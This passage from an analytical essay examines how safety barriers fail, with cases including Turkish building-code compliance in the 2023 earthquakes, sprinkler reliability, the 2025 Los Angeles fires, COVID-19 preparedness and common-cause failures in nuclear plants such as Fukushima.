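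Some evidence does separate the two causes. Vuran and colleagues describe two adjacent, apparently identical blocks in Hatay. One collapsed onto its ground floor, while the other was left leaning, perhaps because its neighbour had struck it. Shaking can hardly explain the difference between blocks so close together, and the paper attributes it to a construction error or a small difference in design. The same survey found newer buildings whose concrete contained rounded gravel, which cement bonds to poorly. Biswas mentions six-centimetre river stones in concrete from a fallen building in Adıyaman.

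Engineers disagree about whether any building that followed the code collapsed. Ilki, Goksu and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Engineering Lessons from the 2023 Kahramanmaras EQs*, maintain that code-complying buildings did not collapse, and that every collapsed building they observed had severe design or construction problems. Their observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators who search the rubble of a collapsed building for defects will usually find some. To know how much the defects mattered, they would also need to know how many buildings still standing had the same ones.

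*Failure of a Code-Compliant Reinforced Concrete Building* describes an apparent counterexample, a new 13-storey block in Malatya, about 100 km from the epicentre. Its designers had reportedly followed the 2018 code, but the block had very few *shear walls*, the stiff concrete walls that resist sideways forces. Their cross-sectional area was about 0.036% of the total floor area, compared with a suggested minimum of 0.25%. Their uneven arrangement also made the building twist, and the unusually tall ground floor was more flexible than the floors above. In a computer model, shaking at the 475-year level was enough to push critical walls past the limit for preventing collapse. This suggests that the building may not have needed extreme shaking to fail.

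The two accounts differ partly over what "complying" means. Ilki and colleagues could reply, correctly, that the Malatya block had a severe design problem. But if its plans met the rules as written, an official checking them would have had no grounds to reject them. Vuran and colleagues found a similar gap, which better enforcement would not have closed, in every Turkish code from 1975 to 2018. The codes allow a building without beams between its outer columns and still let engineers treat it as a ductile frame, which can reduce the design force to as little as an eighth.

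*2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake Doublet*, a June 2026 preprint by Öncü, Varolgüneş and colleagues, draws on visits to 11 cities. It attributes severe damage in newer buildings mainly to inadequate structural systems and to poor construction and site supervision, but it also stresses the extreme shaking near the fault. The evidence is qualitative, so it does not show how many collapses each factor caused.

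### Who checks the building

Türkiye's inspection system developed more slowly than its building code. According to Ilki and colleagues, a 2001 law introduced building inspection in 19 pilot cities, including Gaziantep and Hatay. The law did not cover the whole country until 2011, and until 2019 contractors could choose the company that inspected them. An inspector who depends on a contractor for future work has a reason to overlook problems, even if the inspections are on schedule and the paperwork is complete.

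A building's completion date is therefore a better guide to which code applied than to whether it was inspected. A block finished in 2005 came under the 1998 code wherever it stood, but it came under the inspection law only if it was in a pilot city. The law did not apply elsewhere until 2011. An insurer's model that uses only the completion year would give blocks inside and outside the pilot cities the same vulnerability curve.

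The people who design buildings also need checking. Mustafa Erdik, a professor of civil engineering in Istanbul, told Turner that anyone with a four-year engineering degree in Türkiye can sign any project. Turner gives the example of the Rönesans Rezidans, a 2011 residential complex that collapsed completely. It probably met the regulations and its walls were sufficiently ductile, but the architectural design had flaws.

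A building can also stop complying after the last inspection. Sahin and Elghazouli attribute many of the catastrophic failures to alterations that were not in the plans, such as removing columns to enlarge a shop. After such a change, even an estimate based on an honest inspection at completion would overstate the building's safety twenty years later.

Closer attention may have made schools safer than other buildings. Turner reports that about 5% of roughly 20,000 education buildings in the affected areas collapsed or suffered moderate or severe damage. In a field survey of concrete buildings in the 11 provinces, the share was about 9% for buildings of up to three storeys and 19% for those of four to six. International lenders had supported building schools to the 2018 code, and Turner mentions that many modern schools were made of ductile concrete. The comparison is only suggestive, since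 schools have different layouts from apartment blocks and may have stood further from the fault.

### A model in which every builder follows the code

*Evaluating the Seismic Fragility and Code Compliance of Turkish Reinforced Concrete Buildings* calculated how the buildings would have performed if they had all met their codes. The study modelled 60 concrete buildings of three to eight storeys, half designed to the 1975 code and half to the 1998 code. It subjected each one to 46 earthquake recordings, scaled to match the first earthquake at two stations about 14 km and 55 km from the epicentre. In the 2,760 simulations, the older designs collapsed 9.6% of the time and the newer designs 1.96% of the time.

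Except in tall buildings, the models did better than the real ones.

| Height | Moderate damage or worse in the model | Moderate damage or worse in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 storeys | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| 4 to 6 storeys | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| 7 storeys or more | 16.6% | 14.9% |

The models in the first row all have three storeys, while the field survey includes smaller buildings. The study attributes the reversal for tall buildings to its models' lack of shear walls, which many real towers have.

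The gap is larger in a second comparison. The study applied its rates of collapse and heavy damage (17.17% for older designs and 6.82% for newer ones) to the concrete buildings of Kahramanmaraş and predicted that about 18,090 would be severely damaged or destroyed. The official number was 48,756, or 2.7 times as many.

Part of this second gap exists because the prediction assumes that 58% of the buildings were new and leaves out the 15% that belong to neither age group. If the province had the same mix as the ten provinces in the census and permit records, with 11% new buildings and the rest old, the same damage rates would predict about 34,000, and the real total would be 1.4 times that. Since some new buildings have no permit, the true factor is probably between 1.4 and 2.7.

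Poor compliance is unlikely to account for all of the remainder. The models had regular floor plans and no open ground floors for shops, and they left out the second earthquake and the interaction between buildings and soil. These simplifications made the modelled buildings safer than many real ones, including some that met the code. Still, someone who had credited the nominal barrier before the earthquake, by using the study's damage rates and assuming that builders followed the code, would have expected far too few ruined buildings.

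The size of this error depends on the level of compliance. If q is the share of buildings that meet the code, the collapse probability of an average building is

P(collapse) = q × P(collapse | complies) + (1 − q) × P(collapse | does not comply)

Suppose that new buildings that meet the code have a 1.96% chance of collapsing in such an earthquake, as in the model, and that new buildings that don't meet it are as weak as the 1975 designs and have a 9.6% chance.

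| Share that complies | Collapse probability of an average new building | Compared with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | Equal |
| 90% | 2.7% | 1.4 times as high |
| 80% | 3.5% | 1.8 times as high |
| 50% | 5.8% | 2.9 times as high |

With 80% compliance, the 20% of buildings that violate the code account for 55% of the collapses. Bringing half of them up to code would prevent about as many collapses as a new code that halved the failure rate of every compliant building. The stricter the code, the larger the share of collapses that comes from buildings that violate it, and the larger the error from assuming full compliance.

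### Haiti, Chile and corruption

In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake devastated Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti. Estimates of the deaths range from under 100,000 to more than 300,000. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile. It released about 500 times as much energy but killed just over 500 people, some of them in the tsunami that followed. Haiti had no effective national building code, while Chile had a strict one. Chilean law also made the first seller of a building liable for structural defects for ten years, which gave developers a financial reason to follow the code.

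The contrast exaggerates the effect of codes because magnitude measures the size of the whole earthquake, not the shaking under a particular house. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and began about 25 km from a crowded capital, parts of which stand on soft sediment that amplifies shaking. Chile's began offshore and at greater depth, and spread its energy along a rupture hundreds of kilometres long. No instrument in Haiti recorded the strong shaking of the main earthquake, so researchers cannot precisely match buildings in the two countries by how hard they were shaken. Still, cities near the Chilean rupture shook violently for a long time and very few of their modern buildings collapsed, so distance and soil cannot account for the whole difference.

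In *Corruption kills* (2011), Nicholas Ambraseys and Roger Bilham compared countries' corruption ratings with their income per person, since poor countries tend to be more corrupt and also have less money for safe buildings. They calculated that 83% of deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes over the previous three decades had occurred in countries that were more corrupt than expected for their income. They attributed this to bribes and neglect, which let builders use poor materials and methods and build on sites that inspectors should have rejected.

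Like the 97% in Türkiye, the 83% is a share of deaths, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people in those countries lived in earthquake-prone places. A few enormous disasters, including Haiti's, also dominate the total, so the figure is based on fewer separate cases than the number of deaths suggests. An analyst cannot use it as a failure rate for buildings in a corrupt country. But corruption could plausibly make codes fail in many buildings at once, and an analyst who knows only that a country has a good code should not assume it will get the same results as Florida or Chile.

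## Sprinklers, fire services and emergency response

Every fire that starts beneath a sprinkler system tests it, and American fire departments record the results, so sprinklers are one of the few safeguards whose failure rate an analyst can look up. Fire crews, evacuation orders and epidemic control also save lives, but how often they fail depends heavily on how much else is going wrong at the same time.

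### How often sprinklers fail

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body, compiles the fire departments' records. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners* gives its figures for home fires from 2017 to 2021. Sprinklers operated in 95% of the fires large enough to activate them, and they controlled 98% of the fires in which they operated. Their probability of failure on demand was therefore

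1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069

or about 7%. In roughly five of every seven failures the sprinklers did not operate, and in the other two they operated but did not control the fire. Fires too small to activate a sprinkler don't count, because a pan fire that someone smothers with a lid places no demand on it.

Sprinklers do somewhat worse across all building types. Bieber's *NFPA sprinkler statistics* reports the figures for the same years, and Ahrens's *US Experience with Sprinklers* (2022) gives similar figures for an earlier period.

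| Fires | Sprinklers operated | Controlled the fire when they operated | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, 2017–2021 | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| All structures, 2017–2021 | 92% | 97% | 11% |
| All structures, 2015–2019 | 92% | 96% | 12% |

The rate of 1 in 10 in the office-block example is close to the figure for all structures. Readers could easily take the wrong number from the Pennsylvania guide. It says that sprinklers controlled 93% of large enough home fires and later that they "operated effectively" in 89% of fires, without explaining that the second figure covers every kind of building.

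People cause most of the failures. According to Bieber, someone had turned the system off in 61% of the cases where sprinklers did not operate, and someone intervened by hand in another 15%. Damaged parts and poor maintenance accounted for 9% each, and the remaining 6% were systems unsuited to the type of fire. If the systems that were off had been on, and had worked as well as the others, the failure rate for all structures would have been about 6% instead of 11%. Rohr and Hall had already attributed nearly all failures to operate to shut-offs and other human errors in *U.S. Experience with Sprinklers and Other Fire Extinguishing Equipment* (2005). Sprinklers may therefore deserve more credit than average in a building with an electronic alarm on the valve, and less where contractors often shut it.

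When sprinklers operated but did not control the fire, the water usually failed to reach the flames (48%) or there was too little of it (30%). Bieber suggests that changes in a building's use are often responsible. A hotel might start keeping foam mattresses in a room where it used to store chairs, and a fire there could then be too much for a sprinkler system in perfect working order.

Dry-pipe sprinkler systems hold air in their pipes until a sprinkler opens, which suits them to places where water would freeze. They failed to operate 14% of the time, twice as often as systems with water already in the pipes.

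Even sprinkler systems are less effective when a fire sets off more sprinklers. They controlled the fire 99% of the time when one sprinkler opened, but 82% of the time when 11 or more did. This is not true of every system, since some warehouse systems are designed to open dozens at once. In about 85% of home fires, only one sprinkler opened, so the 7% mostly describes small fires. It also leaves out fires that started in parts of a building without sprinklers, which an estimate for the whole building has to include.

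### Why the death rate exaggerates the effect

There were 8.3 deaths per 1,000 reported fires in homes without sprinklers and 0.9 in homes with them, which is 89% lower. But NFPA Journal (2024) notes that this compares homes by whether they had sprinklers, not by whether the sprinklers operated. Homes with sprinklers also tend to be newer, and newer homes are more likely to have fire doors and hardwired smoke alarms. Ahrens reports that the death rate was 89% lower in homes with both hardwired alarms and sprinklers than in homes with neither, but this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

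Reporting could also distort the comparison. Some sprinkler systems alert the fire service automatically, so the records include small fires that households would otherwise have dealt with themselves. These extra reports lower deaths per reported fire without preventing any deaths.

A rough calculation suggests that homes with and without sprinklers differ in other ways too. In buildings without sprinklers, 82% of deaths occur in fires that spread beyond the room where they started. Applied to homes, that is about 6.8 deaths per 1,000 fires. If homes with sprinklers were otherwise the same and their sprinklers failed 7% of the time, they should have about 0.5 such deaths per 1,000 fires. The actual figure is about 0.2, based on the 24% of deaths in buildings with sprinklers that occur in fires that spread. This is weak evidence, since the percentages cover all buildings and only about 36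 people a year die in fires in those with sprinklers. A sprinkler that fails to control a fire may also slow it enough for people to escape.

The estimated benefit of sprinklers has risen over time, though their reliability has barely changed. Rohr and Hall estimated that sprinklers reduced the chance of dying in a fire by between a half and three quarters, when they operated in 93% of fires large enough to activate them. Ahrens puts the reduction at 89%, with an operating rate of 92%. The difference may be due to a change in the mix of buildings or in the method of counting.

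Comparing buildings with and without sprinklers can also understate the benefit of sprinklers. They appear not to reduce property damage in factories and warehouses, probably because owners install them where they expect the worst fires. An analyst estimating how much protection sprinklers would add to a particular building should therefore start from their failure rate rather than a comparison of death rates.

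### Why ordinary days are a poor guide

A sprinkler is already in the room when a fire starts, and a fire across town usually doesn't affect whether it works. A fire crew has to arrive before the fire has grown too large, and it can fight only one fire at a time.

Suppose a town's crews can handle ten fires at a time and fail to save the building in 5% of the fires they handle. If n fires start together, and n is more than ten, the average probability of failure is

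P(failure | n fires) = 1 − 0.95 × 10/n

With 40 fires in a day, the crews fail in 76% of them. If the town has two fires a day for 364 days and 40 on the remaining day, its crews fail in about 9% of the year's fires, but nearly half of the buildings lost that year burn on the one bad day. An analyst who used the ordinary 5% failure rate for that day would underestimate the rate by a factor of 15, and one who used the yearly average would underestimate it by a factor of almost nine.

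Real fire services can borrow crews from their neighbours, which raises the limit of ten, but this helps much less when the neighbours have fires of their own.

### Los Angeles, January 2025

On 7 January 2025, hurricane-force winds hit Los Angeles after eight months with almost no rain. The Palisades Fire began on the western edge of the city at about 10:30 a.m., and the Eaton Fire began in the mountains above Altadena at 6:18 p.m. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), a study for Los Angeles County, puts the combined toll at 31 deaths and more than 16,000 destroyed buildings. Forecasters had given the authorities days of warning about the dangerous weather.

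The Los Angeles Fire Department's *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025) reviews the department's own response to the fire. On such a windy day, the department would normally send 27 fire companies to a new brush fire, but it initially sent seven, the number for a calmer day. All its available helicopters were already on their way to a fire in Hollywood that had started less than 20 minutes earlier. That fire covered about an acre, and 28 companies and the helicopters soon stopped it from spreading. This suggests that the department could contain one fire that morning but not two, although the Hollywood fire was in a small bowl in the hills, while the Palisades Fire was spreading with the wind from a ridge towards houses.

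Delay hurt the response because the fire grew so quickly. Crews estimated its size at about 10 acres at 10:43 and 200 acres at 11:21, so a crew that arrived about 40 minutes late faced a fire 20 times as large. By midday, only 10 of the 20 engine companies commanders had requested had reached the staging area.

The department also had less capacity than its equipment list suggested. It would have needed another 225 firefighters to staff all the vehicles available that day, including 40 extra engines. Its rules required it to staff them in such weather until 2017, when the rules were loosened, partly to save money, so that it only had to "consider" doing so. Another 40 engines were in the repair yard. The department did not order off-duty firefighters back to work until 7:15 p.m., and by then it had too few working engines for those who came in. According to FireRescue1, the county had 900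 additional firefighters working overtime and had positioned three teams of five engines in advance, but the closest crews to the Palisades were in Woodland Hills and Agoura Hills.

LAFD concludes that the small initial dispatch seriously impeded its efforts, but it is unclear how much more crews would have achieved with a larger one. Strong wind made hoses and water drops ineffective in places and grounded all aircraft at about 7:45 p.m.

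CalEPA's *Palisades Fire and Water Supply Analysis* (2025), a joint memo by six state agencies, explains that the region had plenty of water but could not deliver it fast enough. The main pipe to the area reached its maximum of 37,000 gallons a minute, four times its normal flow. Broken pipes in burnt houses kept leaking, which left less water to protect the other houses. By about 8 p.m., hydrants on the higher ground above Sunset Boulevard had run dry.

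Much of the public argument was about the Santa Ynez reservoir, which held 117 million gallons when full but was empty for repairs. CalEPA calculates that it could have added only 5,500 gallons a minute, or 15%. A full reservoir would have lasted about two weeks at that rate, so its volume hardly mattered on the first night. The agencies judged that the extra water would not have helped for long. That is plausible, but they had no precise data on demand, and their judgement is not independent because one of them had agreed to the draining of the reservoir.

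Evacuation also took time to organise. LAFD received the first emergency call about the Palisades Fire at 10:29 a.m., and at 11:25 a commander asked for the whole area to be evacuated. When dispatchers asked whether this meant an order or a warning, the commander told them to stand by. The first orders went out at 12:07 p.m., 98 minutes after the first call, though CalEPA puts them shortly before noon. Many residents had left by then without any traffic control. Their route passed through the area where fire engines were assembling, and their cars blocked the engines. Police told some drivers to abandon their cars, and a bulldozer later had to clear the road.

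At 7:26 p.m., the county ordered people in Altadena east of Lake Avenue to leave, but it did not order those west of the avenue to leave until 3:25 a.m. Eighteen people died in west Altadena. PBS SoCal's *After action report finds outdated unclear and contradictory alerts* reports McChrystal Group's finding that, just before midnight, firefighters had suggested evacuating the area.

Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) disputes this. It argues that the messages concerned Sierra Madre, a city to the east, and that there was "no failure" to order the evacuation sooner. With every aircraft grounded, commanders could not see where the fire was going, and they did not learn until about 2:18 a.m. that it was spreading into north-west Altadena. McChrystal Group's *Amendment 1 to AAR* (2026) updates the account of the messages but leaves the review's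 findings unchanged. FSRI's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025), a press article about a state-commissioned study, supports the view that there were earlier signs of danger.

Citygate worked for the county at the fire department's request, and Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists state reviews still in progress. But whether anyone was to blame makes little difference to a risk estimate. Even by Citygate's account, it took 67 minutes to turn the information into an order. An estimate should include that delay and the chance that commanders cannot see the fire at all.

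McChrystal Group found a series of weaknesses but no single point of failure. The weaknesses included unclear authority over evacuation orders, more than 900 vacancies in the sheriff's department and an emergency management office with a staff of 37. Most of these would cause little trouble on a day with one small fire.

The response still saved many people. About 22,800 people lived within the final boundary of the Palisades Fire, and 12 died. The fire destroyed 6,837 buildings, while 12,317 that officials had classified as threatened survived. If all of these buildings needed protection, the response failed to save 36% of them. This failure rate is crude, because some buildings would have survived without firefighters, but the response clearly protected lives much better than buildings. A single failure rate for the emergency services would hide that difference.

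### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Countries prepare for epidemics with laboratories, surveillance systems and hospital capacity. The COVID-19 pandemic tested two measures of how well prepared they were. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scored countries in October 2019, a few months before the virus spread around the world. The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores a country's health defences through a review with outside experts.

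An early study by Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither score correlated with how quickly countries detected and responded to COVID-19 or with how many people it killed. Some early studies found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found the same pattern in large European Union countries and the United Kingdom early in the pandemic, when the correlation between a country's GHS score and its COVID-19 death rate was +0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so better-prepared countries then tended to have fewer deaths. Early death rates may have depended partly on which countries the virus reached first, which would make them a poor test of preparedness.

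A country that rarely tests for the virus can also seem to have done well because many of its COVID-19 deaths are missing from the official count. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* therefore used excess deaths in the first wave, the number above what would normally have occurred. In its models, the detection score was the component of the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) most consistently associated with the deaths that official figures did not explain.

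*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted the death rates directly. The ratios below show how a country's death rate changed with each 10% increase in its GHS score, holding income constant. A ratio below 1 means that countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

| Death rate 300 days after the first case | Ratio | Uncertainty range |
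|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Adjusted for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Adjusted for missing deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

Age matters because COVID-19 was much more dangerous to old people, and rich countries tend to have older populations and higher scores. With both adjustments, preparedness seems to have helped, but the top of the range is a ratio of 1.00, which would mean no benefit. The result also depends on how well the researchers estimated the missing deaths.

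The two reanalyses differ on timing. In Goldschmidt's European countries, the benefit appeared only later in the pandemic. In the wider comparison, it was largest at day 100, when the fully adjusted ratio was 0.84, and had weakened by day 300. Goldschmidt's countries are a small and fairly similar group, and his death rates were not adjusted in the same way, so both patterns could be real.

These studies are good evidence that preparedness helped, but they don't give a failure rate. The ratio of 0.90 is an average difference between countries in one pandemic, not the probability that a well-prepared country will stop the next outbreak before it spreads. Almost no country, whatever its preparedness score, kept COVID-19 out for good.

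### Why SARS stopped

Emergency response did stop SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. SARS emerged in southern China in late 2002, infected about 8,000 people in nearly 30 countries and killed almost 800 of them. No vaccine existed, so health services isolated patients and traced and quarantined their contacts. In July 2003 the World Health Organization announced that the outbreak was contained. These measures worked even though Chinese officials had initially concealed the scale of the outbreak.

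The main reason was probably that people with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill. Let R be the number of people each patient infects if nobody intervenes, θ the share of those infections that happen before symptoms appear, and e the share of later infections that isolation prevents. Each patient then infects, on average,

R × [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − e)]

other people. The outbreak shrinks if the result is below 1. With R = 3 and isolation that prevents 90% of later infections, the result is about 0.4 for a disease with 5% of its spread before symptoms, but about 1.4 for one with 40%. For the second disease, even perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would leave each patient infecting 1.2 others. COVID-19 often spread before symptoms appeared, so health services that repeated exactly what had worked against SARS could still have failed.

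Health services, like fire crews, become less effective when overloaded. Suppose a health service can trace and isolate 100 new patients a day during an outbreak of the disease with 5% early spread. At 100 cases a day, each patient infects 0.4 others and the outbreak shrinks. At 150 cases, a third of patients are not isolated, so e falls from 90% to 60% and each patient infects about 1.3 others. The next day's caseload is then likely to be larger. A small delay in starting the response can therefore make it fail.

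SARS is good evidence that isolation and tracing can contain a disease that spreads mainly after symptoms appear, if they start while case numbers are manageable. An analyst who uses the success of 2003 as a base rate for all new respiratory diseases would overestimate how well these measures work.

### What an estimate may credit

A barrier's past failure rate is a fair guide to its future failure rate only if it will face a similar load. This is true of sprinklers in ordinary building fires, because they have faced thousands of them. For most emergency services, an analyst has to compare the demand with the capacity that will be available.

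| Barrier | Load | What to put in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers in a home | One fire, in a room with sprinklers | About 7% failure |
| Sprinklers in other buildings | One fire, in an area with sprinklers | About 11%, adjusted for the type of system and how well people look after it |
| Sprinklers | A fire that opens 11 or more | About 18% failure even when they operate, unless designed for such fires |
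| Fire crews | Fewer fires than they can handle | The local failure rate on similar days |
| Fire crews | More fires than they can handle | A calculation from working engines, staff, travel time and water flow |
| Evacuation | A fast-moving hazard | The chance that people have enough time to receive an order and leave |
| Isolation and contact tracing | Few cases, spread mainly after symptoms | A range based on similar outbreaks |
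| Isolation and contact tracing | Many cases, or much spread before symptoms | Little credit for containment, though they may still slow the spread |

If an estimate covers both ordinary days and disasters, the analyst should treat them as separate initiating events, each with its own failure rate, and add the results, as in LOPA.

In the town with ten crews' worth of capacity, the bad day accounts for 5% of the year's fires but nearly half of its losses. If a catastrophe means losing 20 buildings in one day, the bad day accounts for practically all of the risk. The 5% failure rate on the other 364 days has almost no effect on that risk estimate, even if the town has measured the rate accurately.

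## Barriers that fail together, and the record of nuclear power

The wind that spread the Los Angeles fires also grounded the aircraft that would have fought them. Because of shared causes like this, a long list of good barriers can protect people much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Nuclear power is a good test of how much less. Its plants have many barriers, analysts have estimated how often all of them should fail, and there are now more than 15,000 reactor-years of experience to compare with those estimates. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

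### How a shared cause changes the product

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in every 10,000 times they are needed.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic who fills both with the wrong oil. This cause stops both pumps on 0.1 × 0.01 of demands, or 10 in 10,000. Each pump also fails from independent causes on 0.9% of demands, and those failures coincide slightly less than once in 10,000 demands. The pumps therefore fail together on about 11 demands in 10,000, although each still fails on only 1% of demands.

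For n identical barriers, the formula is

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

where p is the failure probability of one barrier and β, the *beta factor*, is the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables them all. For the two pumps, p is 0.01 and β is 0.1.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
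| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the pumps share a cause of failure, the third pump adds almost no protection, because the rate cannot fall below βp however many pumps there are. An analyst who assumes that three such pumps are independent gets an estimate 1,000 times too low. The petrol tank's figure of one overflow in 100,000 years is likewise correct only if its three barriers share no cause of failure.

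Better pumps do not help much either. If the plant halves the failures that affect only one pump, both pumps still fail about 10 times in 10,000 demands. If it halves the share of failures that affect both, both fail about six times.

The general formula for barriers, which uses conditional probabilities, gives the same result. Once the first pump has failed, the chance that the second also fails is about 11%, because the first failure is evidence that something may be wrong with both. The chance that both fail is therefore 1% × 11%, not 1% × 1%.

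### Why the shared part is hard to measure

A plant can test each pump a thousand times and learn that it fails 1% of the time without learning anything about β. To estimate β, the plant has to test the pumps together, or check the second whenever the first fails. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that analysts generally have much information on how often a component fails, but very little on how often several fail together.

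Emergency diesel generators supply a nuclear plant with electricity when the grid fails. American plants test them one at a time so that a backup is always available, and if one fails its test, they must check the others within 24 hours. In *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, Degonish (2026) calculated how often two generators both fail to start, using a failure rate of 2.22 in 1,000 for a single generator. If the failures were independent, both would fail about 0.5 times in 100,000 demands. He calculated that a shared cause stops both between 1.3 and 3.2 times in 100,000, depending on what one assumes about the tests behind the data.

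These figures imply that only about 0.6–1.5% of a generator's failures are shared, but assuming independence would still make the estimate roughly four to seven times too low. A small shared fraction matters more when the individual generators are more reliable, because independent failures then rarely coincide.

The estimate also depends on very few events. The American data contained about 145 independent failures to start and just one shared failure. Degonish, who works for a power company, combined these data with more general data on other equipment. Under his method, one more shared failure would have raised the estimated shared fraction by about two thirds.

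Several countries therefore pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 2,197 events in which one cause impaired two or more similar components. In 173 of them, every component in the group failed.

| Component | Years of experience, per group | Complete failures | One complete failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
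| Diesel generators | 7,259 | 36 | 202 years |
| Centrifugal pumps | 40,242 | 48 | 838 years |
| Batteries | 6,363 | 5 | 1,273 years |
| Digital control systems | 59 | 5 | 12 years |

A group consists of similar components that do the same job in one plant. The sample in the last row is too small to give a reliable rate, but it is still a reason for caution, because identical computers running identical software can all produce the same error. Most of these failures did no harm because the plant did not need the equipment at the time. Even so, operators of a plant that relies on its diesel generators should not assume that losing all of them at once is nearly impossible.

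### Making barriers different

Human action in design or operation is the most common cause of complete failures, ahead of manufacturing defects. The components in a group usually share one maintenance procedure, and the same people often carry it out. Chatri and colleagues therefore suggest having different staff test and maintain each component, so that a mechanic who misunderstands the instructions disables one pump instead of two.

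Other remedies address other causes of joint failure. A steam-driven pump can keep working when an electric one loses power. Two electric pumps are safer with separate power supplies than on the same cable, and a wall or hill between them helps keep a fire or flood from reaching both. Similarly, using several AI safety techniques helps most if they don't share a weakness.

Each remedy removes only the causes it was meant for. According to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of control systems in nuclear plants, diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them. Chatri and colleagues have started a database of cases in which different types of equipment failed together, often because they were connected to the same electrical system or pipes. It has only nine cases so far, too few to calculate a failure rate, but such cases can have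 a large effect on an estimate because they disable several safety functions at once.

Distance can help even when every barrier fails, because it reduces exposure. Proske, in *Safety Targets for Probabilistic Safety Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plants*, recalls a 1950s rule for American reactors without a containment building. It set a distance of 0.016 × √P kilometres, where P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need about 28 km. A containment building lets people live much closer, but their safety then depends on the building working.

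### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling, which normally requires electricity.

About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the plant, whose operator had planned for about six metres. The water disabled the seawater cooling pumps, generators, electrical panels and many of the batteries. Some air-cooled generators stood above the water but were useless because the panels that distributed their power were in flooded basements. The cores of all three reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions then damaged hoses and cables that workers had laid to cool the other reactors, so an accident in one reactor made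 accidents in its neighbours more likely.

Raju (2014) reports in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that the tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 generators. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, 12 of the 13 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

No serious modern assessment would multiply the failure rates like this. The risk assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, for example, includes 350 groups of components that could fail from a shared cause. It is harder to estimate how often such a cause occurs.

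Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years, and its backup systems then fail once in 10,000 times. Multiplying these gives an estimate of one accident in 100,000 years. If a tsunami high enough to disable all the backups occurs once in 1,000 years, the true rate is about one accident in 990 years, roughly 100 times as high as the estimate. Adding more generators in the same basement would make almost no difference. As with the bad day for the fire service, the calculation has to include the tsunami as a separate initiating event, with failure rates for the barriers close to 100%. Even then, the estimate will be far too low if it assumes such a wave comes once in 100,000 years.

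The same tsunami flooded a second plant, Fukushima Daini, about 10 km to the south. One of its four outside power lines survived, so operators could still monitor and control the reactors, and they prevented any core damage. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, call the event a true near miss and credit outstanding work by the staff. The plant was also lucky, because all four reactors depended on that one line.

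### Eight accidents, or three

The main result of a nuclear plant's probabilistic safety assessment is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal of less than one per 10,000 reactor-years.

Raju compared such estimates with the record. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years. He counted eight core-damage accidents in that time, at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Ukraine (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). That is about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years, a rate five times the goal.

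To see whether this could be bad luck, one can calculate how many accidents to expect if every reactor had just met the goal. The answer is

μ = 15,247 × 1/10,000 = 1.52

If accidents are independent and each reactor-year carries the same risk, the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1.52, the chance of no accidents is 22%, of one 33%, and of two 25%. The chance of eight or more is about 0.02%, or one in 5,300. If Raju's count is right and the assumptions hold, the average reactor almost certainly did not meet the goal.

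However, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, count only five core-damage accidents, and treat the other three as minor because less than 1% of the core melted. At Saint-Laurent, 50 kg of more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted in 1969, and the fuel in one of more than 1,000 channels melted in 1980. Raju describes Greifswald as a partial meltdown, but according to the database, 10 to 30 fuel elements there overheated without melting.

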